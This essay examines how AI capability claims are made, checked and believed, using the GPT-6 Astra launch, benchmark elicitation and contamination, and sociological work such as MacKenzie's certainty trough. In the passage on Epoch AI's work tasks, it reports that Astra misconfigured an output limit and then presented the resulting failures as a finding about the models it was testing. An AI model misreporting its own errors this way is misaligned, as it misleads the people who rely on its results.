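# How claims about AI capability become accepted facts, and who doubts them

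## What a capability claim is, and who makes and checks it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a kind of task, beyond the particular items on a test. Companies use such claims to raise money, customers buy software because of them, and governments rely on them when deciding which systems need safeguards. Few of the people who rely on these claims have seen the tests. Whether a claim is accepted or doubted depends partly on the machines and partly on the people judging them. Sociologists have studied how people make such judgments in other sciences and technologies for decades. Donald MacKenzie, for example, described a "certainty trough", a pattern in which a technology's committed users are more confident in it than either the specialists who produce the knowledge about it or the outsiders who oppose it.

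The AI systems of December 2026 can operate ordinary office software, write working code and prove new theorems. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's newest model "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with uneven gaps (Mollick, 2026).

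### One launch, three claims

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Concluding from the score that AGI has arrived requires accepting three claims: that Astra solved these games, that it can learn unfamiliar environments in general, and that it can do most paid work.

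ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to find out how each one works and what counts as winning. The scoring rewards using few actions as well as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation based this part of the scoring on tests with about 500 members of the public, taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

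Even the claim "Astra solved these games" needs a condition, because the result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and other help given to a model so that a test shows its best performance. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It reached 99.9% in an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping track of its earlier work mattered more on this test than thinking longer.

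ARC Prize treats the two figures as measures of different things. One shows how models compare on equal terms, and the other shows what a model does with its maker's own tools. Both show a large real gain, because every frontier system the foundation tested when the benchmark launched scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

The claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar environments in general needs evidence from other tasks, and those tasks must be new to the model. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. OpenAI worried about this on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% there, but 39.0% on a new set that the company built from flaws of the previous three months. Contamination may not explain the whole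 drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5% in the launch table, so Astra still led on the new set.

Testing a model on fresh items does not show how far a skill extends. ARC Prize's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and the foundation said that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, which is one reason it declined to call Astra AGI. The research group Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game that they knew less about than its decade-old predecessor because it came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, against an estimated 95% for top human players. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Part of the difference is that ARC Prize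 recruited ordinary people, while Epoch compared Astra with experts. Together the results support the claim that Astra can learn new games, but whether it learns them "as well as people do" depends on the game and on the people it is compared with.

A model's skill in one field is also a poor guide to its rank in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

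To check the claim about paid work, someone has to watch a model do such work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and building data tools. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new hire would have, then one attempt with no human help. The leaders, Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls that "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

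This is better evidence about work than any game, but excluding tasks that models can already do will tend to make them look less capable. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Epoch is also a single research organisation, so its tasks represent only a small part of "most economically valuable work".

The gap between layers appeared again in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carried the heading "A new standard for professional work". Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. Epoch repeated its exercise, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found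 that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. These results are compatible because a score can rise a good deal and still be below the level at which an employer hands over the job. Whether a benchmark measures the ability its name suggests is a separate problem, which psychologists call construct validity.

### What each party can see

An evaluator is a person or organization that tests AI systems. Evaluators may work inside a laboratory, under contract to one, in government, or independently, as Epoch does. Evaluators and the people who use their results differ greatly in what they have access to.

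The laboratory, OpenAI, has the most evidence about Astra because it holds the model's weights, its training data and every test run, including those it never publishes. It also sells the model and decides what to publish about it. Its launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort setting, measured in a research environment that may behave slightly differently from the product. OpenAI publishes longer documents, called system cards, with major releases. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) runs from training data through biological and cyber capabilities to safeguards, and includes a change log.

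Benchmark authors know their own tasks thoroughly but know much less about the models. ARC Prize could replay Astra's games move by move and read the model's notes, which used an algebraic shorthand it had invented. But ARC Prize could not see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserved, which made a large difference to the score.

Most independent evaluators work with the model that customers can buy and cannot see its training data. Some also check the benchmarks themselves. In October 2026 Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four more. Government evaluators can have closer access. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines some models before release, mainly in safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or would cause serious harm. Regulators such as the European Commission, which enforces the EU's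 AI Act, have legal powers to demand documents and run their own evaluations, but much of what they read comes from the companies.

Academic critics work largely from the public record and often write about what it leaves out. Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) calls capabilities "contested constructions" and points to a conflict of interest, since the companies that profit from AI products also control much of how those products are tested. One of Grill's cases is a Microsoft Research preprint that described an OpenAI model as an early, incomplete AGI. Outsiders lacked the data to check this, so readers had to decide whether to trust the researchers or their critics. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the model could do what the preprint described.

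Journalists see briefings, advance drafts and whatever a company puts online. Franzen received OpenAI's launch materials early and warned readers on the day of release that the ARC-AGI-3 comparison was not straightforward. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five metrics had changed after publication, some in Astra's favour and some not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

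Only customers know how a model performs on their own work. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said on the launch page that Astra's code needs less iteration to reach production quality, and Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey compared its approach to that of a discerning lawyer. Such testimony bears directly on practical work, but it is hard to weigh because OpenAI selected it and outsiders cannot rerun a firm's private tests.

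The same person or company can have several of these roles. Cognition built FrontierCode, a coding benchmark on which OpenAI reports its scores, and Cognition executive Silas Alberti also praised Astra on the launch page. Greg Burnham of Epoch is quoted there too, saying "end of one era, start of another", and he co-authored the study in which Astra failed Epoch's tasks. This doesn't mean he changed his position, because the quotation is in a section on science and mathematics and the study is about office work.

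### When a claim becomes a fact

To a sociologist of science, an accepted fact is a statement that people use without arguing for it. The classic account is *Laboratory Life* (1979), in which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar traced how researchers established the structure of a hormone called TRF. Early statements about TRF included qualifications about who had found what, by which method, and with what doubts. As other scientists reused a statement, they dropped these qualifications, until "there quickly comes a stage where it is no longer contested" (quoted in Small, 2023, *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?*).

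Small objects that this doesn't explain why the qualifications fell away, and offers an explanation based on probability. The example is the older theory that a part of the brain, the hypothalamus, sends releasing factors to the pituitary gland. Small gives the theory and its rival equal starting probabilities, then estimates how likely each of five pieces of evidence would be if the theory were true and if the rival were. Cutting the blood vessels between the two organs stopped the release of hormones, a result Small puts at 0.7 if the theory is true and 0.4 if the rival is. Another finding counts heavily against the theory, at 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying the five estimates gives 0.0441 for the theory and 0.0252 for the rival, so the theory's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.0441 / (0.0441 + 0.0252), or about 0.64.

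These numbers show how evidence can lead people to accept a statement, with social factors speeding up or slowing down the process. They cannot show how the scientists reasoned, because Small chose them decades later. Multiplying them also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the theory is true. By the same logic, five scores from one laboratory using one harness should be less persuasive than five from separate evaluators.

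Sociologists ask the same questions about claims that turned out true and claims that turned out false. This rule comes from David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh, whose "strong programme" of 1976 called for explaining belief in both with the same types of cause. *Beyond evidence versus truthiness* describes how historians of science had attributed belief in false theories to reputation, interest or power, but saw no need for a sociological explanation of belief in true ones. *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* (Jasanoff, 2007) also gives a practical reason for the rule, which is that participants in a dispute do not know which side is right while it is going on.

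A capability can still be real. Bloor, in a statement of the programme reproduced in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, allows that "naturally there will be other types of causes apart from social ones". Jasanoff points out that both sides in a scientific dispute have to contend with nature. Whether Astra finishes a level is a matter of fact, and we cannot tell from the history of how people came to believe in a capability whether they are right.

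The Astra launch involved two understandable mistakes, one underestimating AI and the other overestimating it. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that humans would continue to need fewer actions than AI, since brute-force systems need many more actions than people. Astra proved that wrong. TNW overstated Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and later acknowledged that the lower figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scores 62.7%. OpenAI had printed the same two scores side by side in its own table, with a footnote about Astra's harness.

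## The certainty trough: who doubts a technology and why

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect people's confidence in a technology to rise with their knowledge of it, with insiders trusting it and outsiders fearing it. His alternative is the certainty trough, which he first described in a study of nuclear missiles.

### How accurate is a missile?

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is MacKenzie's history of how American and Soviet engineers made long-range missiles accurate enough to threaten hardened silos as well as cities. It is mostly about inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track the missile's movements without any outside signal.

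No country has fired a nuclear missile in a war, so the accuracy figures come from test flights, instruments and calculation. The usual figure is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle in which half the warheads should land. Even this definition is open to argument, because if engineers centre the circle on the average point of impact, the figure measures how tightly the shots cluster but not how far the cluster is from the target. If the circle has a radius of 100 metres and its centre is 300 metres from the target, the half of the warheads that land inside it still miss by at least 200 metres.

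MacKenzie relied heavily on interviews to learn how people dealt with such problems. The interviewees included former secretaries of defense and people from the Navy and Air Force missile offices and the Draper Laboratory, which designed guidance systems. MacKenzie was a member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British group that opposes nuclear weapons. In a later conversation, *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), MacKenzie recalled that the interviewees risked criminal penalties for giving away secrets, and said that denouncing them afterwards would have been unethical. The political theorist Langdon Winner thought the book should have condemned the whole enterprise.

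Such interviews can reveal doubts that engineers have no reason to publish, but they depend on who agrees to talk and what the law allows them to say. MacKenzie presents the curve as schematic, so it shows a general tendency and can't be used to read off values.

### The curve and the people on it

The certainty trough is a dip in a graph that plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. On the left are the producers, who design and test the technology and are fairly uncertain about it. The most certain people are in the middle, at the bottom of the trough. They are committed to the technology but only use what the producers tell them. Uncertainty is highest on the right, among people who feel alienated from the institutions behind the technology or are committed to a different technology.

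In the missile case, the producers were the guidance engineers and the specialists who analysed test flights. They worked with error budgets, which list how much each source of error adds to the miss. In an invented example, imperfect gyroscopes typically contribute 60 metres, mistakes in the map of the Earth's gravity another 60, and the fall through the atmosphere 30. If these errors are independent, the engineers add the squares and take the square root, which gives 90 metres. If the first two always push the warhead in the same direction, the total is about 124 metres. Anyone who draws up a real budget has to judge which errors are independent, and remembers having done so.

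The committed users were officers, planners and officials who worked with the finished figure. A planner might want to know the chance that one warhead destroys a silo. The standard formula is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo and C is the circular error probable. It assumes that the shots scatter evenly around the target. With R at 200 metres and C at 100, the answer is 94%, but if C is really 200 metres, it is 50%. A planner who has only the first value of C gets a precise-looking 94% and cannot see the judgements behind it. The accuracy figure had become what engineers call a "black box", a device whose users can ignore what goes on inside.

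Users also have reasons not to examine how the figure was produced. Their plans, budgets and careers may already depend on it being right, and they lack the skills and data to check it.

The doubters at the right-hand end of the curve had little in common politically. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's list of the causes that people supported by citing uncertainty about missile accuracy. Some wanted to keep manned bombers. Others wanted to cancel the MX, a large and very accurate American missile, and adopt a more dovish defence policy. Backers of radio guidance cited the uncertainty to argue against inertial guidance, and advocates of larger warheads cited it because a bigger explosion makes up for a wider miss.

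General Curtis LeMay and Senator Barry Goldwater were among the sceptics, and both favoured bombers. LeMay was hardly an outsider in the ordinary sense, since he led the Air Force in the early 1960s, when it was putting hundreds of missiles into silos. The horizontal axis therefore combines how far someone is from the work with whose side they are on, and in LeMay's case his side mattered more than his distance.

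*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) later described a civilian episode that shows the same positions. In the 1980s researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and offered a mathematical proof that its detailed design matched its specification. *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and a small firm invested much of its capital in technology licensed from the ministry. Computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, then sharply criticised the claim of proof. Sales were disappointing, and in late 1990 the firm's owner told his lawyers to sue. The company collapsed before a court heard the case.

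The journalists and the licensee were at the bottom of the trough because they had been told there was a "proof" and had no practical way to check it. The ministry is harder to place because its researchers had done the work and knew its limits better than anyone, but it was also licensing the result. The critics in Cambridge and Austin don't fit the right-hand side of the curve, because they were specialists who could judge a proof on its merits.

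### Distance lends enchantment

The sociologist Harry Collins reached a similar view of the left half of the curve by following physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, a project he began in 1972. He calls the few specialists who test a disputed claim directly the core set. They know how much unwritten skill an experiment takes, and that a failed replication may only mean that somebody did it badly, a problem he calls the experimenter's regress. People further away see the result but not how hard it was to establish. Collins sums this up as "distance lends enchantment" in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015).

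Collins applies the phrase to time as well. Historians who revisit a classic experiment usually find that it was messier than it now seems. People can therefore become more certain of a claim as it ages, even if nobody repeats the test.

MacKenzie added the right-hand side of the curve by separating remote people who are committed to the technology from those who are not. If distance alone made people certain, the most remote people, such as the bomber generals and peace campaigners, would have believed the missile figures more readily than the planners did.

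Collins says that scientific work looks either decisively perfect or decisively wrong from far away, so his account of enchantment can also explain strong doubt. Imagine that an engineer gives a missile an 80% chance of performing as advertised, a planner 99% and an opponent 5%. The opponent doubts the claim far more than the engineer does, but is nearly as sure that the missile will fail as the planner is that it will work. MacKenzie would put the opponent at the top of the curve, while Collins would say that distance has made both the opponent and the planner overconfident.

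The two accounts agree if the vertical axis stands for doubt about the promoters' claims about the technology. The curve that a questionnaire produces may therefore depend on which question it includes. "How likely is it that the system works as described?" should produce a trough. "How sure are you of your answer?" might produce something closer to a rising line, with the engineers the least sure and both groups of outsiders very sure.

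### When producers are also users

In the missile programmes it was fairly easy to tell who made the knowledge and who used it. Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) found this much harder in climate science. Lahsen observed and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them to study general circulation models, the computer simulations researchers use to project how greenhouse gases may change the climate.

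Many groups contribute to a climate model. Someone who writes the ocean code may depend on another team's cloud code and on measurements that a third team collected and cleaned. That person produces one part and uses the rest. They would need several positions at once on MacKenzie's graph, so Lahsen asks for a picture that has more dimensions and can change over time.

Lahsen's other, more damaging finding is that the modellers were sometimes less able than users of their models to identify the shortcomings. She suspects that this holds to some extent for knowledge producers in general. An atmospheric scientist who has spent years looking at real weather, for example, may spot an unrealistic storm that a programmer who has spent those years improving the code no longer notices.

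Lahsen takes the certainty trough to imply that producers are the best judges of their own technology. The curve only describes how confident people are, though, and a producer can have many doubts and still miss the flaw that matters. Lahsen's evidence is still a reason to check the easy inference that engineers know better than generals because they are less sure. The evidence also affects the shape of the curve. If modellers overlook problems that users can see, they will be more confident than users on those points, and the left side of the curve will be lower than MacKenzie drew it.

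Whether people are right to trust a model also depends on which claim they are judging. Sundberg, writing about climate and weather modelling, cites a 1999 assessment that models of the time simulated large-scale features well. A user could have been right to trust a model on global patterns but wrong to trust it on rainfall in one valley. A single rating of that user's uncertainty about the model would hide this difference.

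### Scientists who need money

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the certainty trough to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s researchers learned to give pig tissue some human genetic markers, and many expected this to stop the human immune system from destroying the organ within hours. One of the main British companies predicted clinical trials in 1996. But when researchers got past that immediate rejection, they met further immune barriers, and the field also faced the risk that animal diseases would spread to patients.

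Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patient representatives about what they had once expected. Much of what they heard fitted MacKenzie's account, since people close to the laboratory work were more aware of what could go wrong. But scientists had also made some of the boldest promises, which the original curve does not predict.

Brown and Michael's solution is that one person can hold both positions. A scientist has a producer's doubts while doing research, but speaks with the certainty of a user of those findings when asking investors for money. Brown and Michael see no necessary contradiction in moving between the two roles, and they do not accuse the scientists of lying. They do see a problem of accountability, because entrepreneurs can gain from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the treatment works, while investors, patients and public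 bodies usually bear the losses if it fails.

This amendment makes the model more realistic but also harder to disprove. A researcher can explain a scientist's doubt by saying she is speaking as a producer, and her certainty by saying she is speaking as a user. To test the model, the researcher would have to identify the role first, for instance from the audience, and only then judge how confident the scientist sounds.

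Brown and Michael also found that the trough changed over time. Kidney patients' associations had pushed hard for xenotransplantation, but a government regulator recalled that their expectations fell quickly once they learned of the obstacles. By the time of the interviews, few people were still confident. Brown and Michael draw this as a narrower trough, with fewer people at the bottom.

Disappointment with one technology did not always make people doubt the next. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the pressure to attract funding. A kidney surgeon thought stem cell research would progress quite quickly, because putting a pig's kidney into a human was "unnatural" and growing human cells was not. Brown and Michael conclude that people close to primary research learn a general lesson about hype, while those who wait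 for its results learn only about the technology that disappointed them.

That conclusion rests on a few quoted interviews, and the way Brown and Michael sorted the interviewees is open to question. They treat the surgeon as a likely end-user of the research, although he had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation himself, which is the same problem Lahsen raised. The evidence for narrowing is also retrospective. People were describing in about 2001 what they had felt ten years earlier, and one of them admitted to being "wise after the event". Asking the same people the same questions in both years would have produced much stronger evidence.

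### Confidence and being right

None of these patterns shows whose confidence is justified. The kidney patients' representative told Brown and Michael that patients no longer expected xenotransplantation in the foreseeable future, which was reasonable given the evidence at the time. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. The early enthusiasts were badly wrong about the date, but so was anyone who took the failures of the 1990s as proof that the idea could never work.

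People at each position can reach a correct conclusion for bad reasons or a mistaken one for good reasons. Committed users may have had years of trouble-free service from a product whose designers still worry about faults that never appear. An opponent may start looking for errors out of self-interest and find a real one. A bomber general's motives are a reason to check the argument about missile accuracy, but they don't affect how accurate the missile is. Producers can be too cautious because they remember every failure on the way to a design that now works.

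A person's place on the certainty trough mainly helps a reader decide what to ask them. The reader can ask a producer which results stayed unpublished and which assumptions the main figure depends on, and can ask a satisfied user whether they checked the claim or took it from the supplier. If a critic raises a specific objection, the reader can test it regardless of what the critic stands to gain.

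### What the curve predicts for AI

MacKenzie drew the curve for missiles, and the amendments come from climate models and transplants, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggests that MacKenzie's ideas about testing may apply to AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Donald MacKenzie* page also lists a February 2026 article by him called "AI's Scale".

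Applying the certainty trough to AI starts with sorting people into its three groups. The producers build and test models, either inside the laboratories or as outside evaluators. The committed users are customers who have built products or working routines on a model, and investors and officials whose plans assume that it works. The third group, on the right of the curve, includes critics who distrust the companies, people whose jobs or skills the systems threaten, and researchers who believe in a different approach to AI.

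| Group | Original curve | With the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who build or test a model | Fairly doubtful | Doubtful about their own tests, more trusting of other teams' work, and sometimes blind to faults that users notice |
| The same researchers, or their executives, addressing investors and buyers | No separate position | About as certain as committed users |
| Customers who rely on the supplier's results | Most certain | Most certain at first, with fewer of them confident after each disappointment |
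| Customers who test the model on their own work | Most certain | More doubtful, because they now produce knowledge themselves |
| Critics and backers of rival approaches | Most doubtful | Most doubtful, but sometimes right about faults that the producers missed |

Lahsen's objection applies especially well to AI laboratories, which divide up the work at least as finely as climate modellers do. An engineer who trains a model may get the benchmark scores from a colleague and the benchmark itself from another organization. No one is simply "the producer", so the amended model predicts that people will most doubt the part they worked on. Ethnographers could check this directly. Engdahl, in *Pixels and Weights*, has already observed how researchers in computer-vision laboratories develop their models.

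Customers can move towards the producers' side of the curve more easily than missile users could, because they can test the product themselves. A general could not try out a nuclear missile on a real target, but a law firm can readily try a model on last month's contracts. Epoch AI made this move when it graded models on its own work. The original curve should describe customers best where they cannot easily check the output, for example when a company buys a system to answer questions that none of its staff could answer.

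If Brown and Michael are right about roles, the same person, speaking about the same model in the same month, should sound more certain at a product launch than in a technical report or a private conversation. This prediction is easier to test. If laboratory staff were equally confident in all three settings, the amendment would lose much of its support. If they were also as confident in private as their customers are, the original curve would fail too.

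It is less clear how the trough should change over time. Brown and Michael studied a technology that disappointed people, whereas AI systems have often done better than expected, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. If failures make the trough narrower, successes should make it wider, as former doubters start to rely on the systems. Some of their confidence would be well founded. The risk is that it spreads from tasks where the systems have succeeded to tasks nobody has tested, much as the kidney surgeon's hopes passed from one technology to the next.

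Opponents of AI also differ from opponents of missiles in what they have reason to believe. Critics of the MX missile gained by arguing that it would miss. A campaigner who thinks AI is dangerous has reason to accept a company's claim that its model can break into computer networks, and to doubt the same company's claim that its safeguards work. Another critic, who thinks the whole industry runs on hype, may doubt the claim about break-ins and find the one about safeguards unnecessary. Both distrust the company, so they would be at the same point on the original graph. A survey that measured only confidence in AI could not distinguish them.

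## From a test score to a claim about real use

People who rely on a test usually care about conditions that differ from those of the test. The sociologist Trevor Pinch, in *Testing—One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993), called the step from test conditions to conditions of use "projection". For example, a manufacturer who runs a pump in a laboratory for a thousand hours projects the result onto pumps in mines and on ships, where the water is dirtier and the maintenance worse.

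Pinch sorted tests by their timing. Engineers run prospective tests before a technology goes into service, current tests while it is working, and retrospective tests after it has failed. Even a retrospective test requires projecting from the test to real use. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman put a clamped piece of rubber seal in iced water at a televised hearing and showed that it did not spring back when released. Anyone who took this as an explanation of the accident had to accept that rubber in a glass of iced water behaves like a seal in a rocket booster on a cold morning.

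MacKenzie had made a related argument four years earlier in *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989), an essay on missile testing. No test reproduces every feature of real use, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. A similarity judgement is the decision that test conditions are enough like real use for the result to apply. Further tests can check one difference at a time, but each of them also differs from real use. Most similarity judgements are so safe that people make them without noticing. A cook who tries a newly sharpened knife on one tomato does not wonder whether it will cut the next. People did notice the judgement in missile testing, because a lot depended on it.

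### Missiles on a different route

The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, they would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Critics pointed out that the Earth's gravity varies from place to place, and that engineers might have unintentionally tuned the guidance system to the Pacific route. If so, warheads that landed close together at Kwajalein could all miss in the same direction on the Arctic route.

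Defenders replied that an accelerometer obeys the same physics whichever way it is travelling. Satellites had also mapped the gravity field over the Arctic, and engineers could calculate the corrections for any route. This is a good reply, but it still relies on a similarity judgement. The reader has to trust that the gravity map is about as accurate over the Arctic as over the Pacific, instead of trusting that a polar flight resembles a Pacific one.

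Besides flying a different route, a test missile was prepared differently. Crews took it out of its silo and shipped it to California, where technicians replaced the warhead with instruments and added equipment to destroy the missile if it strayed. Someone could argue that this extra attention made it more reliable than a missile that had sat in North Dakota for years. Barry Goldwater made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's note on MacKenzie's argument.

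A determined critic can always find some difference between a test and real use, so pointing one out proves little. The objection about gravity was worth answering because the critics identified a specific difference, explained how it would move the warhead, and told the other side what to measure. The same standard is useful for AI. Real work is messier than any benchmark, so pointing this out is a serious objection only when the critic can also say which part of the mess would change the score.

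### Birds and jet engines

Making a test more realistic still leaves its designers to choose which conditions to reproduce. John Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) describes tests in which engineers fire dead birds from a compressed-air gun into a running jet engine. Aviation regulators require these tests because birds do fly into engines. Although the test closely resembles the real event, the engineers still have to choose the weight and number of the birds, their speed, the part of the fan to aim at and how hard the engine is working.

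Real birds are also inconsistent. Two of the same weight can differ in shape and density, and they tumble on the way into the engine. If an engine fails, its maker can fairly ask whether the engine was weak or the bird was unusual. Identical moulded birds would solve this, but they would be less like real geese. A test with mixed flocks and worn engines would be more realistic, but nobody could repeat it exactly. Engineers cannot average out the variation over hundreds of trials either, because each trial may wreck an expensive engine.

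In January 2009 an Airbus leaving New York hit a flock of Canada geese, lost almost all thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. Its engine type had passed the bird tests, but the heaviest bird in those tests weighed four pounds, and Canada geese often weigh twice that. The engines stayed in one piece, which was the main purpose of the heavy-bird test. People who took "passed the bird tests" to mean "will keep flying after hitting birds" had inferred more than the tests supported.

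AI evaluators face the same trade-off. A benchmark with fixed questions and automatic scoring tests every model the same way, and a rival laboratory can rerun it overnight. A test like Epoch AI's, in which staff judge work from their own jobs, is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it takes people's time and depends on one organization's taste.

### Six steps for an AI benchmark

Projecting from an AI test to real use involves several similarity judgements in a row. One such test is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source software projects. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, asks whether a model that scores 60% on this benchmark can therefore resolve 60% of real-world open-source problems. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes six steps.

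**The chosen items.** A score on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified supports a claim about other problems if the 500 are a fair sample, which is doubtful because they come from just 12 projects. Epoch AI also estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are wrong, ambiguous or impossible to solve, so a perfect programmer might score only 90 to 95%. Contamination weakens the claim too, since a model that saw these problems in training may do worse on new ones.

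Selection can make a benchmark too hard as well as too easy. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, a test of office work, and its makers then made them harder, partly with the help of a language model. Epoch AI says it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, deliberately leaves out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where expensive AI will matter most. That is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do.

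On SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two groups of tests. The first group should go from failing to passing, which shows that the patch solved the problem. The second should keep passing, which shows that nothing else broke. A patch can pass both groups and still be unreadable. OpenAI points out that developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works.

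**Elicitation.** A model's score depends on the tools and instructions around it, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Evaluators who provide too little help will underestimate what a skilled customer could get from the model. If they build an elaborate setup for one benchmark, they may overestimate what an ordinary customer will get. The best setup for projecting real performance is the one closest to the intended use, which differs between customers.

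Whether a model is "as good as a human developer" depends on which developer it is compared with and what that developer was allowed to do. On SWE-bench Verified, a model submits one answer, while human contributors usually send a draft, read the objections and try again. METR gives this as a reason not to read its own results as an equal comparison between people and models.

People describe a result on 500 software repairs as a result about "coding" or "software engineering". The broader the ability they name, the more has to be true for the claim to hold. Software engineers also decide what to build, question unclear requests and maintain old systems, and the benchmark tests little of that.

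**Real work.** A model may have the ability and still not be useful in a given job, for example because it lacks access to the files or because checking its output takes longer than doing the task. This step is unnecessary when the test item is itself the work. For example, OpenAI's model proved a theorem about gaps between primes, and people can accept that result without judging how similar the theorem is to other problems. They would need to judge that only to conclude that the model will prove the next theorem too.

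### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Psychologists developed construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, because they wanted to test things they could not observe directly, such as personality. One way to check it is to compare scores on different tests. Scores on two reasoning tests should agree closely (convergent validity), and reasoning scores should agree less closely with scores on a test of something else, such as spelling (discriminant validity). If "reasoning" scores agree just as closely with spelling scores, the test may be measuring general quality rather than reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

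*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the subject, relies on reading papers rather than running new tests. It began with 46,114 articles, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189. A language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 to read in full. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

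Of the articles, 78% defined the ability they were measuring, but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

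Bean and colleagues give an example of how sensible questions can fail as a benchmark. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. That suits the competition, but a benchmark that reuses the questions cannot show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

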